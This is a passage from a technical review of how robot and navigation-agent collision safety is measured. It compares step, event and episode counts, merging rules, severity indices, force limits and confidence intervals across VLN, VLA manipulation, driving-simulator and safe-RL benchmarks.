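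The guard splits long presses into short contacts. Mean event length with the guard is between 1.1 and 1.2 steps for all five agents. An agent that would have pushed against a wall for 80 steps now touches it once, turns, and often touches something else. Between 49% and 62% of the remaining collision steps happen during the guard's escape moves, when the agent hits a boundary that the depth cameras didn't show. Part of the drop in collision steps is by design, because the guard forbids the repeated presses that made up most of the original count.

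To test the explanation, Pham and colleagues merged events that were close together. With the guard, 51% to 71% of events lay within 12 actions of another. Merging them left 0.95 to 2.81 events per episode, fewer than each agent had without the guard.

This supports the explanation, but the comparison favors the guard because it appears to use unmerged counts for the runs without it. StreamVLN's 46.78 events have to fit into at most 500 actions, so the average gap between them is at most about 6 actions, and the same rule would merge many of them too. A fair test would merge events in both sets of runs.

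The choice of count also affects which part of the guard looks useful. Pham and colleagues tested the two vetoes separately on ETP-R1:

| Guard | Collision steps | Events | Episodes that succeed without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 2.60 | 29.1% |
| Veto on repeated steps only | 4.4 | 3.51 | 29.1% |
| Depth veto only | 13.2 | 2.05 | 39.2% |
| Both | 3.2 | 2.65 | 39.2% |

An engineer who could install only one veto would choose the veto on repeated steps if the budget counted steps, and the depth veto if it counted events or episodes. The repeated-step veto works only after the agent has hit something, so it shortens contacts. The depth veto can prevent the first touch, but it can't stop the agent from pushing against something the cameras missed.

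### Successful episodes that contain contact

Under sliding, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful R2R-CE episodes contain at least one collision step, depending on the agent. OmniNav has both the highest success rate, 67.5%, and the highest share of successful episodes with a collision, 56.8%.

These contacts often involve several collision steps and begin well before the end of the route. ETP-R1's successful episodes with contact have a mean of 5.0 collision steps and a median of 3. Across the six agents, the median first contact comes 32% to 46% of the way through the episode.

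The share is higher on RxR-CE, which has longer routes, rising from 41.7% to 79.1% for ETP-R1 and from 40.2% to 78.3% for ETPNav. If contacts started at a constant rate, ETP-R1's successful runs would have to last 2.9 times as long for length alone to explain the increase. Length is probably only part of the cause, because the average percentage of ETP-R1's actions that were collisions also rose, from 4.0% to 10.0%. RxR-CE also uses a different body size, camera arrangement and turning angle.

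A flag averaged only over successes can be misleading when contact causes failure. Switching from sliding to blocking lowered the share of StreamVLN's successes that involved contact from 38.5% to 17.6%. This was the lowest share of the six agents, although StreamVLN had by far the most events in the blocking comparison. Its success rate fell from 56.0% to 27.7%, and many runs with contact became failures and dropped out of the calculation. Across the agents, 44% to 91% of the runs that succeeded with contact under sliding failed under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those that succeeded without contact.

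The guard can raise the share of successes that involve contact even while it reduces collisions. It cut CMA's collision steps by 98% and raised its success rate under blocking from 12.1% to 24.7%, but the share of successes with contact rose from 23% to 49%. Most of the additional successes were runs that would otherwise have been stuck against an obstacle, so they had usually already touched something. Dividing contact-free successes by all episodes avoids this problem because the denominator stays the same. By that measure, CMA improved from 9.3% to 12.7%.

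### How the detection rule changes the flag

All these figures depend on what the software detects as contact. Some navigation programs infer a collision when a forward command produces almost no movement, instead of reading the simulator's collision flag. Pham and colleagues applied both rules to the same runs, with a movement threshold of 0.1 mm. Under sliding, the simulator's flag records contact in 41.7% of ETP-R1's successful episodes, but the movement rule detects it in only 6.4%.

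An agent that scrapes along a wall still moves, so the second rule misses the contact. The rule classifies 77.7% to 87.6% of the R2R-CE episodes with flagged contact as clean. It works better for finding agents that have stopped making progress.

Even then, the agents' ranking depends on the required duration. Pham and colleagues call an episode stuck if five forward actions in a row produce almost no movement, and immobile if the agent ends up less than 0.5 m from where it started over any 40 actions. Under blocking, OmniNav is stuck in 70.5% of episodes, the highest share of any agent, but immobile in only 13.2%, the lowest of the five measured. It gives up after 25 decisions without progress, so it rarely stays in place for 40 actions. StreamVLN has the lowest share of stuck episodes, 43.4%, but is immobile in 54.6%. Its presses average 4.3 steps, so many probably end just before the fifth.

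Driving simulators have their own rules for detecting collisions. nuPlan, a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, defines a collision as an overlap between the bounding boxes of two road users. According to the *Safety* page for SUMO, a traffic simulator, SUMO by default registers a collision when the gap between vehicles on the same road falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 m, even if they don't touch. Users can change this so that only physical contact counts.

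### Where one event ends and another begins

Defining an event as an unbroken run of contact doesn't settle how to count several cases. For example, suppose a robot running at 20 Hz touches a shelf for 20 steps, loses contact for 5, and touches it again for 10. Halfway through the first touch, it also bumps into a box and stays against it for 20 steps.

| What counts as one | Count |
|---|---|
| An unbroken run of contact with anything | 1 |
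| A contact with one object, ignoring gaps of up to 0.5 s | 2 |
| An unbroken run of contact with one object | 3 |
| A step with any contact | 35 |
| A step of contact with one object | 50 |

The robot is touching something from beginning to end, so under the first rule the whole sequence is one event. Hitting the box doesn't increase the count, even if the box is fragile and the shelf is not. Counting contact with each object separately fixes this, but the evaluator has to know what the robot is touching. That information is usually available in a simulator but not from a force sensor in a robot's wrist.

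The second and third rules differ on whether a 0.25 s break in contact with the shelf starts a new event. One reasonable minimum gap is the time the policy needs to respond to a new observation. If the robot acts on images that are 0.3 s old, it moved into the second touch based on an image taken during the first, so both touches arguably belong to the same mistake. After a longer gap, the policy has had time to do something else, so another touch is better evidence of how it behaves.

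A large minimum gap between events can combine separate mistakes into one event. With a 12-action minimum, an agent that bumped into a different chair every ten actions would have only one event per episode. Merging only contacts with the same object would prevent this, but the VLN-SAFE collision flag doesn't identify the obstacle. Publishing event counts for two or three gaps would show how much a result depends on the choice of gap.

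### Merging rules in driving simulators

According to the *Sensors reference* for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the collision sensor produces one event per collision in every frame, and touching several objects at once produces several events. If each frame were one control step, the sensor would report 50 events for the shelf and the box, because its "events" count steps of contact with each object rather than whole collisions.

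A separate tool, ScenarioRunner, turns this output into collisions that people would recognize, and its developers revised its counting rule three times. Version 0.9.7 stopped counting repeated tiny collisions with the same object. Version 0.9.9 fixed an error that counted one collision as several if it pushed the car a long way. Version 0.9.10 fixed the opposite error, in which the tool ignored multiple collisions with scenery.

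An older benchmark could count one long contact as several collisions. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* lists a minimum impact and a number of frames after which continued contact counts as another collision. The defaults are 100 frames for pedestrians, 30 for vehicles and 20 for other objects. If the impact stays above the minimum, pushing against a wall for 90 frames counts as several collisions, while pushing against a pedestrian for 90 frames counts as one. Because the limits are set in frames, their length in seconds depends on the frame rate.

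By default, SUMO avoids long contacts by moving the following vehicle to the next section of its route after a collision. Users can instead set it to issue a warning, remove both vehicles or do nothing. If it does nothing, an overlap can continue.

The merging rule can have a large effect on a final score. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by

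P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is its weight, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. Suppose a car completes a route but scrapes along a barrier, briefly losing contact twice. If the software merges the three touches into one infraction, P is 1/1.6 and the car scores 62.5 out of 100. If it counts them separately, P is 1/2.8 and the score is 35.7.

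## What manipulation benchmarks report and why their rates differ

Three research groups have tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, for unsafe contact in simulation. The share of episodes with a violation ranged from under 3% to over 80%.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) added obstacles to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) built new tasks around obstacles and human hands, and first trained the model on collision-free demonstrations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) used LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changes, and checked recordings of each episode against a list of safety rules.

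| Test of π0.5 | What counts as a violation | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, LIBERO with added obstacles | A collision | 81.3% |
| Cui and colleagues, objects held by human hands, hardest level | A collision, which ends the episode | 10.0% |
| Cui and colleagues, tabletop obstacles, easiest level | A collision, which ends the episode | 2.7% |
| Fan and colleagues, LIBERO | Breaking any rule that applies to the task | 22.4% |
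| Fan and colleagues, RoboCasa-365 | Breaking any rule that applies to the task | 48.8% |

Training explains part of the gap between the reported rates. In Cui and colleagues' tests, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes without training on the new tasks, and still in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. The groups also differ in what they count, when an episode ends, and how much force or movement they allow.

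### Collision-free episodes in SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 16 tasks, each in two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes. The collision avoidance rate is the share of episodes without a collision, or 100% minus the episode violation rate. A collision doesn't end the episode.

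AEGIS is a filter that changes the policy's next action if the gripper would get too close to an obstacle. On the benchmark, it raised π0.5's collision avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9% and its success rate from 50.9% to 68.1%. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system misidentified the obstacle or got its position wrong. Others happened because the filter doesn't protect every part of the arm.

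These two rates give only a range for how often the robot succeeded without a collision. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 50.9% of episodes but avoided collisions in only 18.7%, so in at least 32.2% of episodes it succeeded but also collided. With AEGIS, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was between 46.0%, if every collision happened in a successful episode, and 68.1%, if none did.

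*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) uses SafeLIBERO to test a method that corrects the next ten actions while the model is still generating them. The method's collision avoidance rate was 82.8% and its success rate was 81.6%. The paper describes the collision avoidance rate as a 6.3% improvement over AEGIS, which is a relative change. The rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than AEGIS's, and the share of episodes with a collision was 22% lower.

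Their results for each scenario also show a limit of the flag. In 7 of the 32 scenarios, unmodified π0.5 hit something in all 50 episodes. If a method halved the number of contacts in those scenarios but every episode still had at least one, the share of episodes flagged would stay at 100%.

The comparison with AEGIS may involve different ways of detecting collisions. English and colleagues detect collisions from where objects end up, so they miss any touch that leaves everything in place. Hu and colleagues don't state how they detect collisions.

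The new method's episodes were also longer. In the Object group of tasks, they averaged 305.6 steps, more than the 300 that Hu and colleagues allowed, while AEGIS's averaged 201.3. Collisions occurred in 16% of the new method's episodes and 25.25% of AEGIS's, a reduction of 37%. Adjusting for episode length with the formula for contacts that begin at a constant rate gives 0.57 collisions per 1,000 steps for the new method and 1.45 for AEGIS, a larger reduction of 61%.

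The smaller figure is probably more accurate, because English and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the policy issuing neutral actions, and an arm that barely moves starts few collisions.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

In LIBERO-Safety, the robot must not touch certain objects or press too hard on delicate ones. Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only episodes completed without a violation. A separate collision rate gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

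On the hardest tasks with hand-held objects, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. The other 38.7% failed without a collision, often because the arm hesitated, took a poor route or went for the wrong object. With a tenth as many training demonstrations, the collision rate was 12.7%.

Each episode stops at its first violation, so the flag, the event count and the step count are equal. A 10.0% collision rate is therefore also an average of 0.1 collision steps per episode.

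This rate is harder to convert into collisions per second. Cui and colleagues list average execution times of about 355 s, but SafeLIBERO's longest episodes last only 27.5 s, so the figures may be control steps. At 20 Hz, mistaking steps for seconds would make the number of collisions per second look 20 times lower than it is.

### Opportunities, summed costs and damage

Some harm depends on the order of events. Letting go of a cup is safe only once it rests on the table. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that safety tests based on LIBERO mainly check one moment at a time and offer limited support for rules about order.

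*SafeManip* (2026) checks rules of this kind on RoboCasa365 and LIBERO, and divides the violations of each rule by the number of opportunities to break it. Suppose two policies each run 100 episodes, with at most one cup picked up per episode. The first picks up 100 cups and drops 10, while the second picks up 20 and drops 5. The first has the higher episode violation rate, 10% against 5%, but it drops 10% of the cups it lifts, while the second drops 25%. Across seven policies, *SafeManip* found that higher task success did not necessarily mean safer execution.

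VLA-Arena adds up a cost over the whole episode, as SafeVLA does. Fan and colleagues describe five of its task groups as dedicated to safety. A study that uses the benchmark may still leave out the cost. For example, *LoopVLA* (2026) tested a new VLA design on VLA-Arena's easiest level and reported the average success rate across all task groups.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports cumulative safety cost and risk exposure time, and divides episodes into safe and unsafe successes and failures. Its 66 scenarios cover five robot types. Even the strongest policy had a substantial cost and some unsafe successes, and changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary changes to the instruction. According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark normalizes its cumulative cost, so recovering the total requires the number it was divided by.

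*OopsieVerse* (Fan et al., 2026) estimates damage instead of counting contacts. It converts forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids into mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. Each object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a task counts as safely completed only if every object stays above 95. The safe-completion rate therefore loses the health score's distinction between a scratch and a break, since an object at 94 rules out safe completion just as an object at 0 does.

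### Choosing safety rules for each task

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO and 9 on RoboCasa-365, for a total of 22,500 episodes. Their software records forces, positions and torques while the policy performs the original task, then scores the recording. It uses eight rules, but not every rule suits every task:

| Rule | Limit | Example of a task without this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | Opening a drawer |
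| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | Pressing a microwave button |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | None |
| Movement of an object not involved in the task | 5 mm | Turning a stove knob |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | Putting a bottle in a wine rack |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Pushing an object without lifting it |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m | None |
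| Contact between parts of the arm | Any | None |

Tags on each task determine which rules apply. The tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle in the wine rack, because that requires a tilt of about 60° and the rule would count every success as unsafe. It also doesn't apply to an empty bowl, which has nothing to spill. Missing data can rule out a check too. Neither furniture rule applies to LIBERO, for example, because its recordings don't identify furniture contacts separately.

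An exemption from a rule lasts for the whole episode. For example, one LIBERO task is to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. Turning the knob moves part of the scene, so the rule about moving other objects doesn't apply, even while the robot carries the pot.

The safety rate is the share of all episodes that meet every applicable rule. The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all episodes in which the robot completes the task but breaks a rule. Dividing the success-but-unsafe rate by the success rate gives the share of successes that were unsafe.

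Fan and colleagues' two main results use different denominators. Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, 15 succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, and these left 18% to 28% of all episodes unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke a rule. The gap between the benchmarks remains when the denominators match:

| Measure | LIBERO, 15 policies | RoboCasa-365, 9 policies |
|---|---|---|
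| Unsafe episodes, as a share of all episodes | 18–28% | 47–59% |
| Unsafe successes, as a share of successes | 17–25% | 38–56% |
| Unsafe successes, as a share of all episodes | 17–24% | 12–38% |

The success-but-unsafe rate can favor a policy that often fails. On RoboCasa-365, the older model π0 had the lowest rate, 12.3%, but completed only 32.4% of its tasks. RLDX-1, tested from the same starting positions, had a rate of 24.0%, but it was safe in 53.1% of all episodes, compared with 44.1% for π0. Counting only successes also misses much of the harm, because policies broke a rule in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones.

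Some violations may come from the task rather than the policy. In a RoboCasa-365 task that involves moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run broke a rule, regardless of the policy. Fan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the violation is unavoidable. Someone still has to decide whether the task requires hard contact or the rule needs an exception.

### Scoring the worst moment

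A contact of 201 N and a contact of 500 N both exceed the 200 N limit, so both make the episode unsafe. To separate them, Fan and colleagues add a Violation Severity Index. For a quantity with an upper limit, such as force, the severity of a violation is

d = min(1, (peak value − limit) / (severe value − limit))

For contact force, the severe value is 400 N. A 201 N contact scores 0.005, a 300 N contact scores 0.5, and a 500 N contact scores the maximum of 1. Other rules have their own severe values, such as 10 mm for moving another object and 30° for tilt. The scores put newtons, millimeters and degrees on one scale, but equal scores don't mean equal harm.

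Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it is safe, and the index is the average over all episodes. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe episodes gives the average severity of an unsafe episode. On LIBERO, the older model OpenVLA-7B had a smaller share of unsafe episodes (22.6%) than GR00T-N1.7 (28.0%), but its unsafe episodes were more severe, averaging 0.77 against 0.60.

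Much of that difference comes from the arm touching itself, which always scores 1 because the rule has no scale. Episodes with this self-contact contribute 0.071 to OpenVLA-7B's index of 0.174, but only 0.011 to GR00T-N1.7's index of 0.169.

The index ignores how long a violation lasts. Fan and colleagues give a practical reason, based on the longest unbroken violation in each violating episode. For force, the median was one control step (0.05 s) on LIBERO and four (0.2 s) on RoboCasa-365. For moving another object, it was 42 steps on LIBERO and 47 on RoboCasa-365.

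An object that the robot moves with a single touch stays out of place because nobody puts it back. A step count would count every step until the object was back in place or the episode ended. Nudging a plate by 6 mm could then count as 42 steps, while a 500 N impact counted as one. The severity index scores the nudge at 0.2 and the impact at 1.

The disadvantage is that repeated or prolonged harm doesn't raise the score. Ten impacts of 300 N score the same as one, and a steady push of 190 N scores 0 however long it lasts. Fan and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure cumulative harm. They also warn that the simulator smooths out brief impacts, so peak forces are partly a product of the software.

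### How the limits affect the rates

Fan and colleagues took the 200 N limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and used it as a stand-in for household safety. They then applied other limits to the same recordings:

| Force limit | Average safety rate, LIBERO | Average safety rate, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
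| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

On RoboCasa-365, raising the limit from 100 N to 500 N almost triples the safety rate. At a limit of 200 N, the best and worst of the nine policies differ by only 12 percentage points.

Rates also depend on how long a force violation must last to be counted. Requiring at least two control steps removes 64% of violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Under this rule, the 15 high-scoring LIBERO policies are unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes.

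Fan and colleagues conclude that moderate changes to the limits leave the ranking of policies largely stable. The ranking is less stable when the force limit changes. With a limit of 500 N, the policy with the best safety rate lost its sole lead in all five groups of tasks.

Starting positions may also affect the rate. On the same ten LIBERO tasks, π0.5 was safe in 75.5% of episodes in the main test and 85.0% in a later one with different starting positions and a longer time limit. The later test was the baseline for an experiment that trained the model on pairs of successful episodes, one safe and one unsafe. Training raised the safety rate to an average of 90.8% over three runs. This 5.8-point gain is smaller than the 9.5-point difference between the two tests, so comparing the trained model with the main test result would have been misleading.

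### Four studies side by side

| | Hu and colleagues | English and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Episode flag | Episode flag | Episode flag | Episode flag and worst severity |
| Control frequency | 20 Hz | Not stated | Not stated | 20 Hz |
| Episode limit | 300 or 550 steps | Not stated | Not stated | The original benchmark's limit, such as 220 steps |
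| What ends an episode | Success or time limit | Not stated, but success can follow a collision | Any violation, success or time limit | Success or time limit |
| Violation threshold | Not stated | Final position of objects, distance not stated | Contact with certain objects, or gripper force above an unstated limit | Eight published limits |
| Denominator | All episodes | All episodes | All episodes | All episodes, or successes for one measure |

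All four studies report an episode flag, but each flag records something different. Even the two studies that use SafeLIBERO set different time limits.

### Converting a collision rate into a cost

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether unfiltered π0.5 would meet a budget of 25 violating steps per episode on SafeLIBERO. The average step count is the violation rate times m, the events per violating episode, and L, the steps per event:

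E[S] = 0.813 × m × L

Hu and colleagues publish neither m nor L. If every collision episode had a single one-step contact, the average contact time per episode would be 0.81 steps, or 0.04 s. If the robot were in contact for almost the entire episode, the average could approach the mean episode length of 278.2 steps, or 13.9 s. The true figure lies between these limits.

The constant-rate formula converts a violation rate of 81.3% to roughly 1.7 collisions per episode, provided that collisions don't cluster. It gives no finite answer for the seven scenarios where every episode had a collision, and it doesn't estimate how long each collision lasted.

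Using another study's data to fill in the missing numbers is risky. In one *SafeDojo* test, episodes with a collision averaged about 31 contact steps. With that figure, π0.5 would average 25.3 contact steps per episode, slightly over the budget. But the *SafeDojo* figure comes from a single task and a different policy that was trained to avoid contact. If π0.5's contacts were 10% shorter, it would be within the budget.

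### How certain the rates are

A rate from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate. For yes-or-no outcomes, Fan and colleagues use the Wilson interval. If a fraction p of n episodes contain a violation, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no violations, because it gives an interval of zero width. In one LIBERO task, OpenVLA-7B had no violations in 20 episodes. The Wilson interval for its safety rate runs from 83.9% to 100%, so the true violation rate could be as high as 16%. Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real arm, in which 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe, giving an interval of 6% to 34%.

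When a test records no violations, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit for the true violation rate, q. The chance of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This limit is slightly lower than Wilson's because it allows for error in only one direction.

| Episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
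|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one run in twenty includes a collision requires at least 59 clean episodes. A clean test puts a much looser limit on the number of violating steps. After 20 clean episodes of 300 steps each, the collision rate could still be up to 0.139 per episode. If every episode with a collision consisted entirely of contact, that would average 0.139 × 300, or about 42 violating steps per episode.

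Step and event counts need a different method, because steps within an episode aren't independent. Suppose 4 of 200 episodes contain a 40-step press and the rest have no violations, for an average of 0.8 violating steps per episode. Treating the 160 violating steps as independent gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92, which is too narrow because there were only four presses, and another 200 episodes could easily contain two or seven.

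The solution is to resample whole episodes, which is called bootstrapping. A computer draws 200 episodes at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every step of each. It calculates the average, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. In this example, the interval is about 0.2 to 1.6, more than five times as wide. Fan and colleagues use this method with 10,000 repetitions for their severity index. Bootstrapping doesn't help when every episode is clean, because every resample is clean too.

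Episodes from the same scenario also resemble one another. In the 24 SafeLIBERO scenarios outside the Long group, English and colleagues' method had a higher collision avoidance rate than AEGIS in 13 and a lower one in 11. The differences ranged from 68 points better to 32 points worse. The average gain was 5.7 points, but treating each scenario as one observation gives a 95% interval from about −4 to +15. The benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that the new method would avoid more collisions than AEGIS in other scenarios.

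### A log that supports every count

Fan and colleagues' data format contains most of what other researchers would need. It stores the length of a control step, whether the episode succeeded, and the bodies and force involved in each contact at each step. It also marks missing measurements as unavailable instead of recording them as zero violations.

A complete log would have one row per episode, including the clean ones, with the task, starting position, control frequency, number of steps, time limit, outcome and reason for ending. It would also list the rules that applied and how many opportunities the robot had to break each one. A second table would list every contact, with times from the physics simulator or force sensor rather than the slower control loop. For the 20-second episode with a tap, a brush and a press, it might look like this:

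| Bodies in contact | Start | End | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper and jar | 2.95 s | 3.00 s | 240 N |
| Forearm and shelf | 7.45 s | 7.95 s | 30 N |
| Gripper and box | 14.95 s | 16.95 s | 60 N |

If all three contacts count as harmful, these rows give 3 events, a flag of 1 and 2.55 s of contact. Readers can also calculate the step count at any control frequency and merge contacts separated by any gap they choose. Only the tap counts under a 200 N limit, and both the tap and the press count under a 50 N limit. The press may have exceeded 50 N for only part of its 2 s, so readers would also need the force at every physics step to recalculate steps or contact time for a new force limit.

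## Weighting a contact by how long it lasts

A log that records the start, end and force of every contact lets an engineer weight contacts as well as count them. Contact time is an integral over the episode, in seconds:

τ = ∫ x(t) dt

Here x(t) is 1 while the robot is in harmful contact and 0 otherwise. The force-time integral, or impulse, also weights each moment by the contact force F(t):

J = ∫ x(t) F(t) dt

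Its unit is the newton-second (N·s). A steady push of 10 N for 3 s has an impulse of 30 N·s.

Suppose the average forces in the episode with three contacts are 40 N for the tap, 10 N for the brush and 60 N for the press.

| Contact | Duration | Average force | Impulse | Share of events | Share of contact time | Share of impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | 0.05 s | 40 N | 2 N·s | 33% | 2% | 2% |
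| Brush | 0.5 s | 10 N | 5 N·s | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| Press | 2 s | 60 N | 120 N·s | 33% | 78% | 94% |

As with contact time, multiplying each sample by the time between samples makes the total independent of the control frequency. The press contributes 40 × 60 × 0.05 = 120 N·s at 20 Hz and 100 × 60 × 0.02 = 120 N·s at 50 Hz. This works only if the samples are close enough together to capture the contact.

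Sampling at 20 Hz is too slow for the tap. Its average force is 40 N, but if it peaks at 240 N, a single sample could be anywhere from almost 0 to 240 N, so the estimated impulse could be anywhere from almost 0 to 12 N·s, when the true value is 2 N·s. A simulator with 2 ms physics steps takes 25 samples of the same tap. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) measured contact forces on volunteers, sampling impacts at 10,000 Hz and slow clamping at 200 Hz or less.

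Impulse also accumulates during contact the task requires. A gripper that holds a cup with 10 N for 30 s accumulates 300 N·s, more than twice the total for the three harmful contacts, so x(t) has to exclude normal grasping.

### The longest run of violating steps

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose measuring how long violations last to judge how safely a policy explores during training. They compare two paths with similar total costs, where the longest violation lasts 8 steps in the first and 3 in the second. They consider the first more harmful and less useful for learning, because the agent spends its time deep inside the forbidden area instead of finding its edge.

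Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of violating steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest result in each batch of training episodes and average these over the batches in each third of training. Within an episode, the measure counts only the longest violation, much as Fan and colleagues' severity index counts only the worst. The episode with three contacts would therefore score 40/400, or 0.1, with or without the tap and the brush.

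To test it, Eckel and colleagues built a small simulated task called Circle2D. The agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the center. The best permitted position is in a corridor that cuts into the zone from the left. Each step in which the agent touches or enters the zone counts as 1 toward a limit of 5 per episode, and episodes last at most 50 steps. The hardest of the four levels adds cutouts where the agent can get stuck short of the best position.

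The table shows results for three of the five algorithms tested on that level, averaged over three training runs. WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst half of episodes, and TRPO-Lagrangian combines a standard training method with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Measure | CPO | WCSAC | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate during training | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
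| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Cost per episode after training | 8.28 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but late in training their EMCC values correspond to runs of 10 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC in a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. The batch sizes strengthen this comparison, because CPO scored lower even though each of its values is the worst of the ten episodes in a batch, while WCSAC collected only one episode per batch.

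The trained policies rank in the opposite order. WCSAC's final policy has almost no cost, while CPO's exceeds the budget. EMCC therefore measures harm during training and can't replace a test of the finished policy.

The results for TRPO-Lagrangian show a more serious weakness in EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC late in training because it takes a short route straight through the forbidden zone. Nine violating steps in a row are only 18% of a 50-step episode, but they exceed the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the total cost.

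The two measures also rank two algorithms differently on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot circles inside a boundary. SAC-Lagrangian, another algorithm with an adjustable penalty, had a higher cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). Eckel and colleagues treat TRPO-Lagrangian's longer violations as a danger that the cost curve doesn't show. But SAC-Lagrangian spent about twice as much of its training in violation, so it is safer only if long violations do disproportionate harm.

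EMCC is still counted in steps, but dividing by episode length cancels the control frequency. A 2 s press in a 20 s episode scores 0.1 at both 20 Hz and 50 Hz. However, the same press in a 40 s episode scores 0.05. Reporting the longest contact in seconds would avoid this dependence on episode length.

There is little sign that other researchers have adopted the measure. Eckel and colleagues used it only for evaluation and left a training objective based on it to future work. Newer methods still limit total cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), for example, makes exploration more cautious when the expected cost would exceed the budget.

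### Brief and sustained contact in robot standards

Engineers who install robots beside people already treat brief and sustained contact differently. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, the source of Fan and colleagues' 200 N limit, separates transient contact, such as a bump to an arm that can move away, from quasi-static contact, such as a hand trapped against a table. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, put the boundary at 0.5 s and report that the force and pressure limits for transient contact are at least twice the quasi-static ones. The doubling doesn't apply to the skull, forehead or face.

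Transient and quasi-static contact differ both in how long the contact lasts and in whether the person can move away. These criteria can conflict, because a robot can trap a finger for 0.2 s or push a free arm for 2 s. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), a test protocol from an EU-funded project, handles trapping by splitting the force curve into a transient phase for the first 500 ms and a quasi-static phase after that. Each phase has its own maximum force and pressure, so a robot that traps a hand has to meet both the impact limits and the lower clamping limits.

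Experiments by Behrens and Pliske support separate limits for clamping and impact. The researchers clamped volunteers with a hand-cranked rod and struck them with a pendulum, gradually raising the load until the volunteer felt slight pain. Pain thresholds were higher for impacts, and the type of load had a statistically significant effect at all 28 body locations tested. For blunt contact with the jaw muscle, they propose limits of 50 N for clamping and 70 N for impact, so a 60 N contact there would be acceptable if it were brief but not if it were sustained.

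The difference varies widely across the body. Their proposed impact limit is 1.1 times the clamping limit at the temple and 2.8 times at the end joint of the forefinger. At 17 of the 28 locations the ratio is below 2, so doubling the clamping limit there would allow more force than the measurements support. The limits are set at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the measured pain thresholds were at or below them, and a contact within the limits can still hurt.

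These experiments are good evidence that people tolerate a brief impact better than clamping. Because they compared two kinds of load rather than a series of durations, they can't show whether the boundary belongs at 0.5 s, or whether tolerance falls suddenly or gradually as contact lasts longer.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 keeps the distinction between quasi-static and transient contact. Its part on complete robot installations, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066 and includes an informative annex, "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact". Zanella and colleagues report that the annex carries over the methods unchanged and that the two documents are technically equivalent on these limits. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the standard now defines both types of contact, which the 2011 edition did not.

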